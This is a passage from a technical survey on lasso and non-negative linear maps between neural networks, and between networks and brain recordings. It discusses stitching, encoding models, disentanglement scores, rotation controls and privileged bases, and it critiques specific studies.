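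The result appears to conflict with that of Li and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues interpreted maps with a sparsity of about 95% in conv1 and 99% in conv2, but they measured the error in the activations and never ran the target network on the mapped activations. A map that explains a quarter of the variance, as theirs did in conv2, might well ruin the accuracy of a stitched network.

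Shrinkage may also have contributed to the collapse. A strong penalty makes the predicted activations too small, and the target's later layers were trained on activations of the usual size. Csiszárik and colleagues don't mention refitting the remaining weights, so we can't separate this effect from the loss of source units.

Task-loss matching can partly avoid this problem because it adjusts the weights to suit the later layers. It can also ignore variation that doesn't affect the choice between ten classes. Csiszárik and colleagues found that task-loss matching also did better than direct matching when they limited the map's rank instead of its number of non-zero weights, so its advantage isn't specific to sparse maps. Direct matching improved significantly when they gave large activations more weight in the error, which suggests that task-loss matching does better partly because squared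 error counts variation that the task doesn't need.

High accuracy from a sparse task-loss map is also weak evidence that the representations match. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched separately trained ResNet-18 networks, the corresponding layer gave the most accurate stitch in only 35% of cases with task-loss matching, compared with 66% with direct matching. They also trained detectors to distinguish mapped activations from the target network's normal ones, and in most cases these could separate the task-loss activations almost completely. Their maps had no L1 penalty, but adding one would not keep the mapped activations close to normal ones. They argue that task-loss matching can still show that two layers are not functionally similar. By the same reasoning, a sparse task-loss map is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds.

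### Language models

Single-unit matches seem to be much rarer in language models than in the early layers of image classifiers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently had a counterpart that activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal in later stages, and that removing them significantly increased the models' loss.

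The remaining neurons could still correspond to small groups of neurons in another model, as Li and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. A lasso map would be a natural test of this, but there seems to be no published test on neurons. Most recent maps between language models are dense. For example, *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) uses ridge regression, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) minimises squared error with no L1 term.

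Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) appear to have published the only L1-penalised maps between the raw activations of language models, in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. They paired each of five source models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with each of four smaller target models, making 20 pairs. For each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they recorded the residual stream at the last token and scaled this vector to length 1. They fitted the maps on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

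The average R² was 0.343 with ridge regression and 0.014 with the lasso. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the models' shared information is spread over the full activation vector and can't be recovered from a sparse subset of dimensions.

The result doesn't justify this conclusion, because they tried only one penalty, λ = 0.0001, which may have been too strong. Numbers in a vector of length 1 are tiny when the vector has thousands of dimensions. Llama-3-8B, one of the source models, has 4,096 dimensions, and Llama-3.2-1B, one of the targets, has 2,048. The covariance between a typical source dimension and a typical target dimension is therefore at most about 1/√(4,096 × 2,048) ≈ 0.00035. At that scale, the penalty would exclude a typical source dimension unless its correlation with the target dimension was above 0.29.

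Even this calculation makes nonzero weights look too likely, because it assumes that the activations average to zero. Every prompt ended with the same word, "Answer:", so the activation vectors probably shared a large component, which centring removes. If the part that varied between questions made up less than 29% of the squared length in both models, a typical weight would be zero however strongly the two dimensions were correlated.

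The calculation assumes that the software divided the squared error by 2n, as scikit-learn does. The paper's formula has no such factor, and without it the penalty would be about a thousand times weaker, too weak to explain the result. But an R² of 0.014 is almost exactly what a map with nearly all its weights at zero would score. The lasso did about as well as predicting the average and much better than the control with shuffled questions, which scored −0.274. Armstrong and colleagues, however, describe the lasso's score as barely above that control.

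The dataset was also small for this purpose, with at most 572 training questions for thousands of source dimensions. Even if the source dimensions were independent, Wainwright's threshold implies that 572 samples are enough to identify only about 32 relevant dimensions out of 4,096. If a target dimension depended on 100 source dimensions, 98% of the weights in its column of the map would still be zero, but the lasso couldn't reliably identify those 100.

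A fairer test would use many more inputs, standardise the activations and fit the lasso over a range of penalties. For each penalty, it would count the non-zero weights and measure the held-out R² after a least-squares refit. If R² stayed far below the ridge result until the map used hundreds of source dimensions, that would be good evidence that no small set of the original dimensions is enough to predict the target.

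## Sparse and positive maps from networks to brain recordings

An encoding model maps a network's activations to recorded brain activity. The source is a layer of the network, and the target is a set of recordings from a person or animal shown the same images as the network. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), each target dimension is a voxel, a small block of brain tissue whose signal combines the activity of many thousands of neurons. With electrodes, each dimension can be a single neuron.

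Most encoding models are dense. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), a typical example, uses ridge regression, chooses the penalty by cross-validation, and scores each voxel by the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new images. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) calls this correlation the encoding score. Unlike R², it does not change when all predictions shrink by the same factor. If every prediction is exactly half the correct size, the encoding score is still 1, but R² is 0.75. Brain responses also vary each time someone sees the same image, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The highest achievable score is called the noise ceiling.

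Deep networks are the most accurate encoding models of the visual cortex, but *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) notes that it is hard to say which image features they compute. A sparse map could help by linking each voxel to a few units that a researcher can inspect, but only if those units respond to the same things as the voxel.

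### Predicting a face area from face units and scene units

Prince, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, tested this on the fusiform face area (FFA), a brain region that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Their source was layer fc6 of an AlexNet trained without category labels, and they compared its responses to several image categories to find the 100 most face-selective and 100 most scene-selective units. If an encoding model is sensitive to what units respond to, the face units should predict the FFA's responses better than the scene units.

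They used fMRI data from four people. For each voxel and each set of 100 units, they fitted maps by least squares, ridge, lasso and elastic net, with and without requiring all weights to be non-negative. They fitted each map on 1,000 images and tested it on 515 others.

With unconstrained weights, the scene units predicted the face area as well as the face units did with every method. With non-negative weights, the face units scored about the same, but the scene units' scores fell sharply. The sign constraint therefore separated the matched units from the mismatched ones, which the L1 penalty alone did not do.

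The reason is that scene units and face-selective voxels often have negatively correlated responses. Suppose a standardised scene unit has a correlation of −0.6 with a standardised voxel. If it is the only source unit, a lasso with λ = 0.1 gives it a weight of −0.5 and predicts the voxel as well as it would from a face unit with a correlation of 0.6. The non-negative lasso gives the scene unit a weight of zero. More generally, reversing the sign of a source unit's activations doesn't affect the predictions of least squares, ridge, the lasso or the elastic net, because the weight can change sign without changing any penalty.

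The two sets might still have differed in how many units the lasso used to reach the same accuracy, but Prince and colleagues don't report how many weights were non-zero. Their main comparison used a penalty of 0.1 for every method. They later tried ten penalties from 0.01 to 10,000, which improved the lasso and elastic net further. If they used the usual 1/2n convention, a lasso on standardised data sets every weight to zero at a penalty of 1 or more, so only the three smallest penalties, up to about 0.22, could have produced a usable lasso map.

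*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) extended the approach to 11 regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. With a non-negative lasso, the units with matching selectivity were nearly always the best predictors. Their average correlation with measured responses was 0.58 in one part of the FFA and 0.69 in a scene area. With ordinary linear regression, every set of units predicted reasonably well. This comparison changes both the penalty and the sign constraint, so the smaller FFA experiment is better evidence about which one matters.

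Calling the scene units mismatched may also be too simple. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that category-selective areas represent more than their preferred category, including finer distinctions within categories and coarser ones between them. Some of the scene units' success in predicting the FFA could therefore come from features that the FFA represents.

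### Tuning reorientation

Prince and colleagues also proposed a score for how much a map has to change the source units' responses to fit a target. For one target, let m_i be the weight of source unit i, and let cos θ_i be the cosine similarity between that unit's activations and the target's across the test images. For centred data, this is their correlation. The tuning reorientation is

Θ = Σ |m_i| (1 − cos θ_i) / Σ |m_i|.

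Θ is 0 if every unit with a non-zero weight has the same response profile as the target, and 2 if they all have the opposite profile. Suppose a map gives a weight of 0.5 to a face unit with a cosine of 0.8, and −0.5 to a scene unit with a cosine of −0.6. Then Θ is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.9. A map that used only the face unit would have a Θ of 0.2. A map with a single weight of −1 on an exact negative copy of the target is as sparse as possible and predicts perfectly, but its Θ is 2.

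In the FFA experiment, the target in this formula was the map's predicted response, not the measured one. The score separated the two sets of units even with unconstrained weights, because the scene units needed much more reorientation. Among the non-negative methods, the lasso best balanced high accuracy with low reorientation, so sparsity was still useful alongside the sign constraint.

Prince and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 106 networks, predicting both the FFA and the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to scenes. Face and scene units again gave similar encoding scores, and if anything the face units were better for both areas. Mismatched units had higher Θ. All these maps used ridge regression with unconstrained weights, so the experiment tests Θ on many networks but doesn't test the non-negative lasso. The test is also fairly easy, because Θ measures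 how differently the units and voxels respond, and it was likely to be high for mismatched units that the researchers had picked for responding to the wrong category.

### Should the weights be non-negative?

Prince and colleagues justify the constraint by arguing that negative weights in an encoding model might use information that the network's next layer can't access, because a ReLU passes on only positive activations.

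The argument is flawed because the sign of an activation does not determine the sign of the weight applied to it. After a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, but the next layer can multiply them by negative weights. For example, a unit in that layer could compute the face response minus the scene response. Brains also contain inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of the cells they connect to.

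The argument is stronger for activations recorded before the ReLU, because the next layer never receives their negative values. But an encoding model could also use those values with a positive weight. Applying the ReLU before fitting would prevent this without restricting the weights.

In the study of 11 regions, Prince and colleagues also read object categories out of the network, using an L1 penalty and no stated sign constraint. About 85% of the weights were below 0.001 in magnitude, and accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than without the penalty. They explain that this readout models connections within the network, whereas the non-negative map is meant to align the responses of two systems with as little remixing as possible.

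That second purpose is a better justification. A non-negative map tests whether a voxel responds to the images that activate the selected units, which is a narrower question than whether those units contain the information needed to predict the voxel's response. There is some evidence that high activation matters for the network's performance. When Prince and colleagues switched off a category-selective group of units, the network tended to lose more accuracy on the categories that had activated those units more strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy.

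The constraint can also give a low score to source units that carry the right feature. In the distractor example of Haufe and colleagues, the exact map subtracts one source unit from another to cancel the distractor, which a non-negative map can't do. If the feature and distractor have equal variance, the best non-negative map gives the unit containing the feature a weight of 0.5 and achieves an R² of 0.5. A low score under the constraint may therefore mean that the source units respond to different things from the target, or that the map needed negative weights to remove unrelated signals.

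### Scores computed from the weights

Encoding scores measure accuracy, but a researcher can also score how close the map is to a one-to-one correspondence. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, did this for networks trained on computer-generated images. The target dimensions were the known properties used to create each image, such as an object's angle and colour. They fitted a lasso from the network's units to these properties and calculated two scores from the absolute weights:

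- **Disentanglement** is high if each source unit helps to predict only one target.
- **Completeness** is high if each target depends on only one source unit.

Both use entropy, which measures how evenly a total is divided. For completeness, divide the absolute weights in column j by their sum to get proportions P_ij. With p source units, the score for target j is

C_j = 1 + Σ_i P_ij log_p P_ij,

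where a zero proportion contributes nothing. The score is 1 if there is a single non-zero weight and 0 if all p weights have the same magnitude. Disentanglement applies the same formula to each row, with a logarithm to base q, the number of targets.

The following map has four source units and two targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
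| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | unused |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | unused |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 1 | |

Target 1 divides its weight equally between two of the four units, so its completeness is 1 − log₄2 = 0.5. The average completeness of the two targets is 0.75. Overall disentanglement is an average over the units, weighted by each unit's share of the total absolute weight. Unit 1 has a third of the total and unit 2 has two thirds, so overall disentanglement is 1/3.

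Changing the −0.5 to 0.5 would leave both scores the same, so they can't detect the problem Prince and colleagues found, where a map predicts a face area by reversing the responses of scene units.

Completeness also depends on the number of source units, including unused ones. A target with two equal weights scores 0 if the source has only those two units, 0.5 if it has four, and 0.92 if it has 4,096. A wide layer can therefore get a higher score than a narrow one even if both maps use the same number of units per target.

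The penalty also affects the scores. In the two-source example from the section on the L1 penalty, completeness rises from 0.03 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 0.6, although the source and target haven't changed and the map is much less accurate. Eastwood and Williams chose the λ with the lowest validation error and reported prediction error as a separate score, which they call informativeness.

They compared four methods of learning a ten-dimensional representation from images of a teapot that varied in angle and colour. The scores depended heavily on how they measured each unit's importance. The disentanglement score for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images into a few latent variables and reconstructs them, was 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with a random forest, which can fit nonlinear relationships. They warn that both scores become invalid if the data determine the underlying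 properties only up to a rotation, because the alignment of the units with those properties is then arbitrary.

### Alignment with single neurons

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) applied the completeness score to brain recordings, calling it "alignment". The targets were 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, recorded while the monkeys viewed 2,100 faces. The sources included a β-VAE, a VAE trained with extra pressure to keep its latents independent. Its latents tended to correspond to recognisable properties such as age, gender or smiling.

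They fitted a lasso from the latents to each neuron and used the sparsest map whose cross-validated error was within one standard error of the lowest. They then weighted each neuron's completeness by its share of the total absolute weight, so neurons that the latents couldn't predict had little influence on the result.

The β-VAE had a higher alignment score than every other model tested, including a large face-recognition network and a hand-designed model of faces. It scored about as high as small subsets of the recorded neurons did when used to predict the full set. A random baseline with the same sparsity as the β-VAE scored much lower, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the result.

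Alignment dropped substantially when Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them. This is good evidence that the β-VAE's latents match individual neurons better than they match arbitrary combinations. But each mixture was a weighted average with non-negative weights, so the mixtures may have been much more alike than the original neurons. Even if the original neurons were uncorrelated, their mixtures would have a typical correlation of about 0.64. A random rotation would have mixed the neurons without adding this similarity.

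Latents can also align well with neurons without capturing most of what the neurons represent. The β-VAE contained less information overall than most of the other models. Only about 10% of neurons had a single latent that explained more than half as much of their variance as all 50 dimensions of the hand-designed model did.

Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023), in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, also found that models can predict neurons about equally well but differ in alignment. They predicted 141 neurons in a motion-processing area of the macaque brain from two kinds of VAE, each with 420 latents. The best average correlations were 0.517 for a VAE with latents arranged in a hierarchy and 0.509 for a standard one, but the hierarchical VAE had higher alignment for almost all training settings.

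For the neurons, they computed these scores by fitting a ridge regression instead of a lasso and measuring how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each latent's values. When they used the lasso to measure how well the latents captured known properties of the images, the results depended strongly on the penalty. The ridge-based score avoids treating zeros created by the lasso penalty as evidence of alignment, although it still depends on the number of latents.

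### Inter-animal transforms

All these methods require choosing which maps to allow. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using the inter-animal transform class, the strictest set of maps that predicts one individual's responses from another's, in the same brain area, as accurately as possible. A network resembles the brain if these maps can predict brain responses from the network, and network responses from the brain, about as well as they can predict one brain's responses from another's.

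Searching every possible set of maps is infeasible, so the study compared a few standard ones. A good set should predict the same area accurately across individuals while keeping different areas distinct. The study measured this specificity with the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different individuals and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.375. A stricter map might raise these to 0.9 and 0.95, which lowers the score to about 0.05. Very strict maps can therefore make areas harder to distinguish, because they fail to match the same area across individuals.

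In fMRI data from people viewing 1,000 images, ridge regression had the best accuracy and specificity across seven visual areas. The lasso did worse on both, with or without non-negative weights, and soft matching, which pairs individual units or voxels, did worse still. Prince is also an author of this study, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups.

Part of the lasso's loss of accuracy may come from shrinkage. Thobani and colleagues scored the maps by R², which falls when predictions are too small, whereas Prince and colleagues used correlation. A least-squares refit on the selected voxels would help to separate the effect of shrinkage from that of selection. Voxels are also a poor test of whether single neurons correspond, because each voxel averages a different population of cells in each person. In recordings of individual mouse neurons, soft matching was again less accurate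 than ridge regression, but the most accurate map also allowed for the nonlinearity between a neuron's input and its firing rate.

The human results make a low score from a non-negative lasso harder to interpret. If the lasso predicts one person's face area poorly from another person's, a similarly low score for a network is little evidence that the network differs from the brain. Researchers who use the constraint should therefore also report the score for the same kind of map between pairs of people, using the same number of images.

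## How the choice of axes determines sparsity

A map's sparsity depends on the axes that describe the activations as well as on how the two networks are related. Let Q be a p × p rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Replacing the source activations A by AQ describes the same points with rotated axes. If we also replace M by QᵀM, the predictions are

(AQ)(QᵀM) = A(QQᵀ)M = AM,

exactly as before. R² stays the same. So does the sum of squared weights in each column, which means that a ridge penalty doesn't change either. But the L1 norm of the weights does change, often by a large factor.

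### A sparse column after a random rotation

If a target unit is an exact copy of one source unit, its column in the map has a single nonzero weight of 1 and an L1 norm of 1. If the source axes for that unit and one other are rotated by 45° in their shared plane, the column has two weights of magnitude 0.71 and an L1 norm of 1.41.

In p dimensions, a random rotation turns the column into a random vector of length 1. Its entries are close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√p, so their average magnitude is about √(2/(πp)). The expected L1 norm is p times this, or about √(2p/π). For 512 source units this is about 18, not far below the maximum of √512 ≈ 22.6, which occurs when all the weights have the same magnitude.

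The table shows what the lasso does with this column when the source units are uncorrelated and have unit variance.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the exact weights | 1 | 18 |
| Non-zero weights at λ = 0.1 | 1 | about 12 |
| R² at λ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| R² after refitting | 1 | 0.16 |
| Source dimensions needed for an R² of 0.5 | 1 | about 64 |
| Source dimensions needed for an R² of 0.9 | 1 | about 228 |

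Both columns of the table describe the same two networks, so a map can be dense even when the networks have identical features on rotated axes. The dense four-unit map in the first section is an example, because its matrix M, with weights of ½ and −½, is a rotation. If we describe the source activations by AM instead of A, the map becomes the identity.

Every linear map is sparse for some choice of axes. Any matrix M has a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ is zero off its diagonal. Rotating the source by U and the target by V gives the map UᵀMV = Σ, which has at most one non-zero weight in each column. A researcher who can choose both sets of axes after seeing the data can always get a map this sparse, so sparsity is informative only if the axes are chosen some other way, such as by using the networks' own units.

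Even then, a sparse map shows only that the two sets of axes agree with each other, and the units of both networks could still be polysemantic.

### The rotation control

Randomly rotating the source axes and refitting the lasso tests whether the sparsity depends on the original axes. A fair comparison plots held-out R² after refitting against the number of source dimensions, for the original axes and for several random rotations. The original axes matter if, for example, five original units predict a target unit as well as 60 rotated dimensions do. If the curves coincide, the sparsity has another cause.

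One such cause is low-dimensional activity. Suppose the activations of a 512-unit layer vary along only three directions. Almost any three axes then determine the whole activation vector, so a map with three weights per column can be exact on the original axes and on nearly any rotated ones. The map's sparsity is therefore no evidence that the units are special.

Rotating the target axes instead tests whether individual target units are easier to predict from a few source units than random mixtures of target units are.

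If the source units are correlated, the rotated axes have unequal variances even when the original units were standardised, and this biases the lasso towards high-variance axes. Standardising again after the rotation removes the bias but also changes what a ridge map would predict, so it seems best to report results with and without it. Without it, a ridge map should make identical predictions before and after the rotation, which is a useful check on the code.

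### What the L1 penalty gains from the right axes

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) worked out how much a learner can gain by favouring the given axes. He calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Neural networks trained by backpropagation from normally distributed starting weights are rotationally invariant, and so is logistic regression with a squared penalty, but logistic regression with an L1 penalty is not.

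Ng proved that when a few inputs are enough to predict well, L1-penalised logistic regression needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the total number of inputs. He notes that the result extends to least squares. For any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a problem with only one relevant input where the number of examples needed grows at least linearly with the total number of inputs. If that total rises from a thousand to a million, a logarithmic requirement doubles, while a linear one grows a thousandfold.

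The difference arises because a rotationally invariant algorithm treats a target that depends on one input just like a target that depends on a mixture of all the inputs. It can't benefit when the relevant direction lies on an axis.

Ng's simulations used 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, with one relevant input. As he added irrelevant inputs, error barely rose with the L1 penalty but approached 50%, the rate for random guessing, with the squared penalty. The L1 penalty was also clearly better when the relevance of the inputs fell exponentially, so that every input mattered a little.

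Comparing the lasso with ridge regression is therefore a rough test of the axes when samples are scarce. If the lasso predicts held-out activations much better, the source axes probably match the way the target depends on the source. With millions of samples, both methods can predict well whatever the axes are, and the number of source dimensions the lasso keeps is more informative than R².

### Why a nonlinearity singles out some axes

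Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged if something about the network encourages features to align with the basis's axes. They give the neurons of convolutional networks and the hidden neurons of transformers as examples, but warn that features often don't align with the neurons even in these cases.

Functions such as the ReLU encourage a network to use particular axes because they act on each unit separately. In a network with no nonlinearity, a layer can rotate its activations and the next layer can undo the rotation, so any axes would work equally well. A ReLU between the layers prevents this, because rotating the activations before it changes the result. For example, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45°, to (1.41, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

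Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether training could compensate for rotating a layer's pre-activations (the values before the ReLU). They took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations, and the error increased about as much as it did when they left those layers with random, untrained weights. Networks with ReLUs therefore work much better with some axes than with others.

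*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests a single network for privileged axes by measuring whether activation vectors are unevenly distributed around suspected axes, including in their negative directions. This test can show that a layer has privileged axes, but we need to compare at least two networks to find out whether they share the same ones.

### Do separately trained networks share axes?

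Brown and colleagues' other results suggest that wide networks mostly don't converge on the same units. They matched the units of two networks one-to-one to maximise the total covariance, and call the resulting measure permutation correlation. If wide networks converged on the same units, this measure should approach 1 as width increases, but it stayed nearly constant from a standard ResNet-20 to one 32 times as wide. It was also lower for pairs of trained networks than for pairs of random ones, except at the narrowest width.

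In earlier work, researchers could average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy after reordering the units to match. This suggested that the networks were nearly the same up to the order of their units, but wide networks seem to tolerate averaging largely because they are robust to noise. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also became less harmful as networks got wider when they skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

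Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found evidence for shared axes with a measure that can compare layers of different widths. Soft matching gives every source unit a total weight of 1/p and every target unit a total weight of 1/q, and divides these weights among pairs of units to maximise

Σ P_ij corr(a_i, b_j), with all P_ij ≥ 0.

When the layers have equal width, the score is the average correlation after the best one-to-one matching. Unlike a lasso map, soft matching must match every unit in both layers. Khosla and Williams give the example of a six-unit network that contains copies of two uncorrelated three-unit networks. A lasso map from the large network to either small one would be exact, with one nonzero weight per column. Soft matching gives only 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

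They then gradually rotated one network's activations from the original axes to random ones and recomputed the score. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers. The same happened when they compared a ResNet-20 with a VGG16, and when they compared networks trained on different datasets. If the relationship between the two networks' axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no systematic difference.

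Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the test at every convolutional layer of four architectures trained on ImageNet. The table gives the range, across layers, of the average correlation after one-to-one matching.

| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes | Advantage of the original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10–202% |
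| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–181% |
| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22–81% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42–90% |

They describe the percentages as drops, but a score can't drop by 202%, so they must be relative to the rotated score.

The rotated scores are surprisingly high, since the best matching between random axes in a layer of 512 uncorrelated units would give an average correlation of only about 0.13. A score of 0.74 probably means that the units in some layers share so much of their variation that almost any two mixtures of them are correlated. A high matching score is therefore weak evidence of shared axes until we subtract the score for a random rotation.

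Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brain recordings. They found that the axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also linked these axes to advantages such as using fewer active neurons.

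### How both sets of results can hold

Brown and colleagues showed that networks don't converge on one complete set of axes, and the rotation experiments showed that their axes agree more than chance would predict. Both results are consistent with partial agreement. Suppose that two layers of 512 uncorrelated units span the same space, that a fifth of the units match exactly, and that the remaining units in one layer are a random rotation of those in the other. The average matched correlation would be about 0.3, which is far below 1 but above the 0.13 or so that would remain after a random rotation of the whole layer. A lasso map between these layers would have about 100 columns with a single weight and about 400 dense ones. The average number of weights per column would describe neither group, so it is better to report the whole distribution.

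Many different sets of axes might work well even though random rotations fail. A random set would still be very unlikely to be one of them.

Kapoor and colleagues found that trained networks had higher alignment than untrained ones on every measure, including one-to-one matching, but Brown and colleagues found the reverse for most widths. Differences in dataset, architecture and width may explain the disagreement, as may Kapoor and colleagues' use of only the central position of each channel. It is also possible that the activations of some untrained networks vary along very few directions, which would raise the matching score for any axes. Training could then lower the raw score while making the axes agree more. Rotating the untrained networks' activations as well would help to settle this.

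Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether shared axes help performance in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, adding an objective that either increased or decreased one layer's soft matching score with a reference network. The networks trained to match the reference were more accurate whichever layer the objective targeted, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But a network can also lower its soft matching score by representing different information, which could reduce accuracy whatever its axes are. A cleaner test would penalise only the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones.

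### When linear agreement forces axes to agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, two networks whose pre-activations agree linearly must also agree on their axes. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) predicts one network's pre-activations exactly from the other's, without losing any information. They are strongly aligned if the map matches single units to single units, up to a scale factor.

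The theorem assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, with a ReLU between them, and that the task uses the units being matched. A unit is used if its pre-activation is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and its weight into the next layer is non-zero. Two units that switch on and off at exactly the same inputs count as one. Under these conditions, every used source unit has its own counterpart in the target.

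The proof relies on the kinks that ReLUs create:

1. There are two routes from the source's pre-activations at the first layer to the target's at the next. One maps across to the target and then applies the target's ReLU layer. The other applies the source's ReLU layer and then maps across. Weak alignment at both layers means that the two routes give the same result.
2. The first route has a kink wherever a used target unit's pre-activation crosses zero, and the second has one wherever a used source unit's does. The affine maps can't create a kink, and because they lose no information, they can't remove one.
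3. The two sets of kinks must therefore coincide. Each used source unit z_j is zero on the same flat surface as some mapped target unit.
4. Two affine functions that are zero on the same flat surface are proportional, so the target unit equals αz_j for some α ≠ 0.

For example, suppose the source has two units, z₁ and z₂, and the target's units are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The first layers are weakly aligned, but the source's next layer bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while the target's bends along the diagonals. No affine map can turn one set of bends into the other, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned if both networks use both units.

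For a lasso map between pre-activations, the theorem predicts a single non-zero weight in the column of each matched target unit. This weight can be negative, so a non-negative lasso could miss the match. The matched units may also be polysemantic.

The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the source units are matched, where d is the width of the source layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which a network of the same general architecture can reach the required loss. This bound weakens quickly as networks get wider. If a standard ResNet-20 reaches a given loss, m is at most the width of its layer, so for a network 32 times as wide, the theorem guarantees a match for at most 1/32 of the units, about 3%. The theorem is therefore consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that wide networks have largely different axes.

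Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often not tiny in real networks, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, and they agree that measuring the ratio will require experiments such as pruning or narrowing layers.

Exact weak alignment is also unrealistic. An approximate version of the theorem subtracts a term that grows with the squared errors of the two affine maps. The size of this term depends on a constant that the paper doesn't calculate for any architecture, so we can't yet work out how accurate the maps must be for the bound to guarantee anything. An R² of 0.7 at two adjacent layers might not be enough.

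A further theorem assumes linear agreement between two networks only at the final layer. If neither network has redundant units at any layer, their axes generally match at the earlier layers too. The exceptions form a set of parameters with measure zero. Random parameters would almost never fall in this set, but training might favour it.

It seems premature to suggest, as Yamins and Nayebi do, that the choice between strict and flexible measures of similarity matters less than researchers think. Kapoor and colleagues found that linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, while one-to-one matching did worse than either. Thobani and colleagues found that linear maps between separately trained networks fit much better before each ReLU than after it. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this as a sign that the ReLUs perform a necessary function. But if each target unit were a positive multiple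 of one source unit, the maps would fit about as well after the ReLU, since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for positive α. The poorer fit suggests that many target units aren't multiples of a single source unit, although negative multiples could also contribute.

### The transformer residual stream

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity to fix its axes. Every component of a transformer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices without changing the output. The only exception in a standard transformer is layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the axes. In theory, the coordinates should therefore be arbitrary, and a lasso map between two residual streams should be dense.

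However, real models have some unusual coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified a small number of outlier dimensions in ten transformer models, including GPT-2. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters but could significantly disrupt its performance.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. They measured the kurtosis of each activation vector's entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the entries would be roughly normally distributed and the kurtosis would be 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after the activations were randomly rotated.

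They then tested several explanations:

- **Layer normalisation.** A version that doesn't depend on the axes left the outliers in place.
- **Numerical precision.** Rotating the weights of the trained model had almost no effect on its loss.
- **Usefulness.** Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the other components performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

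The remaining possible cause was the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. It reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model and found no privileged basis when SGD replaced Adam.

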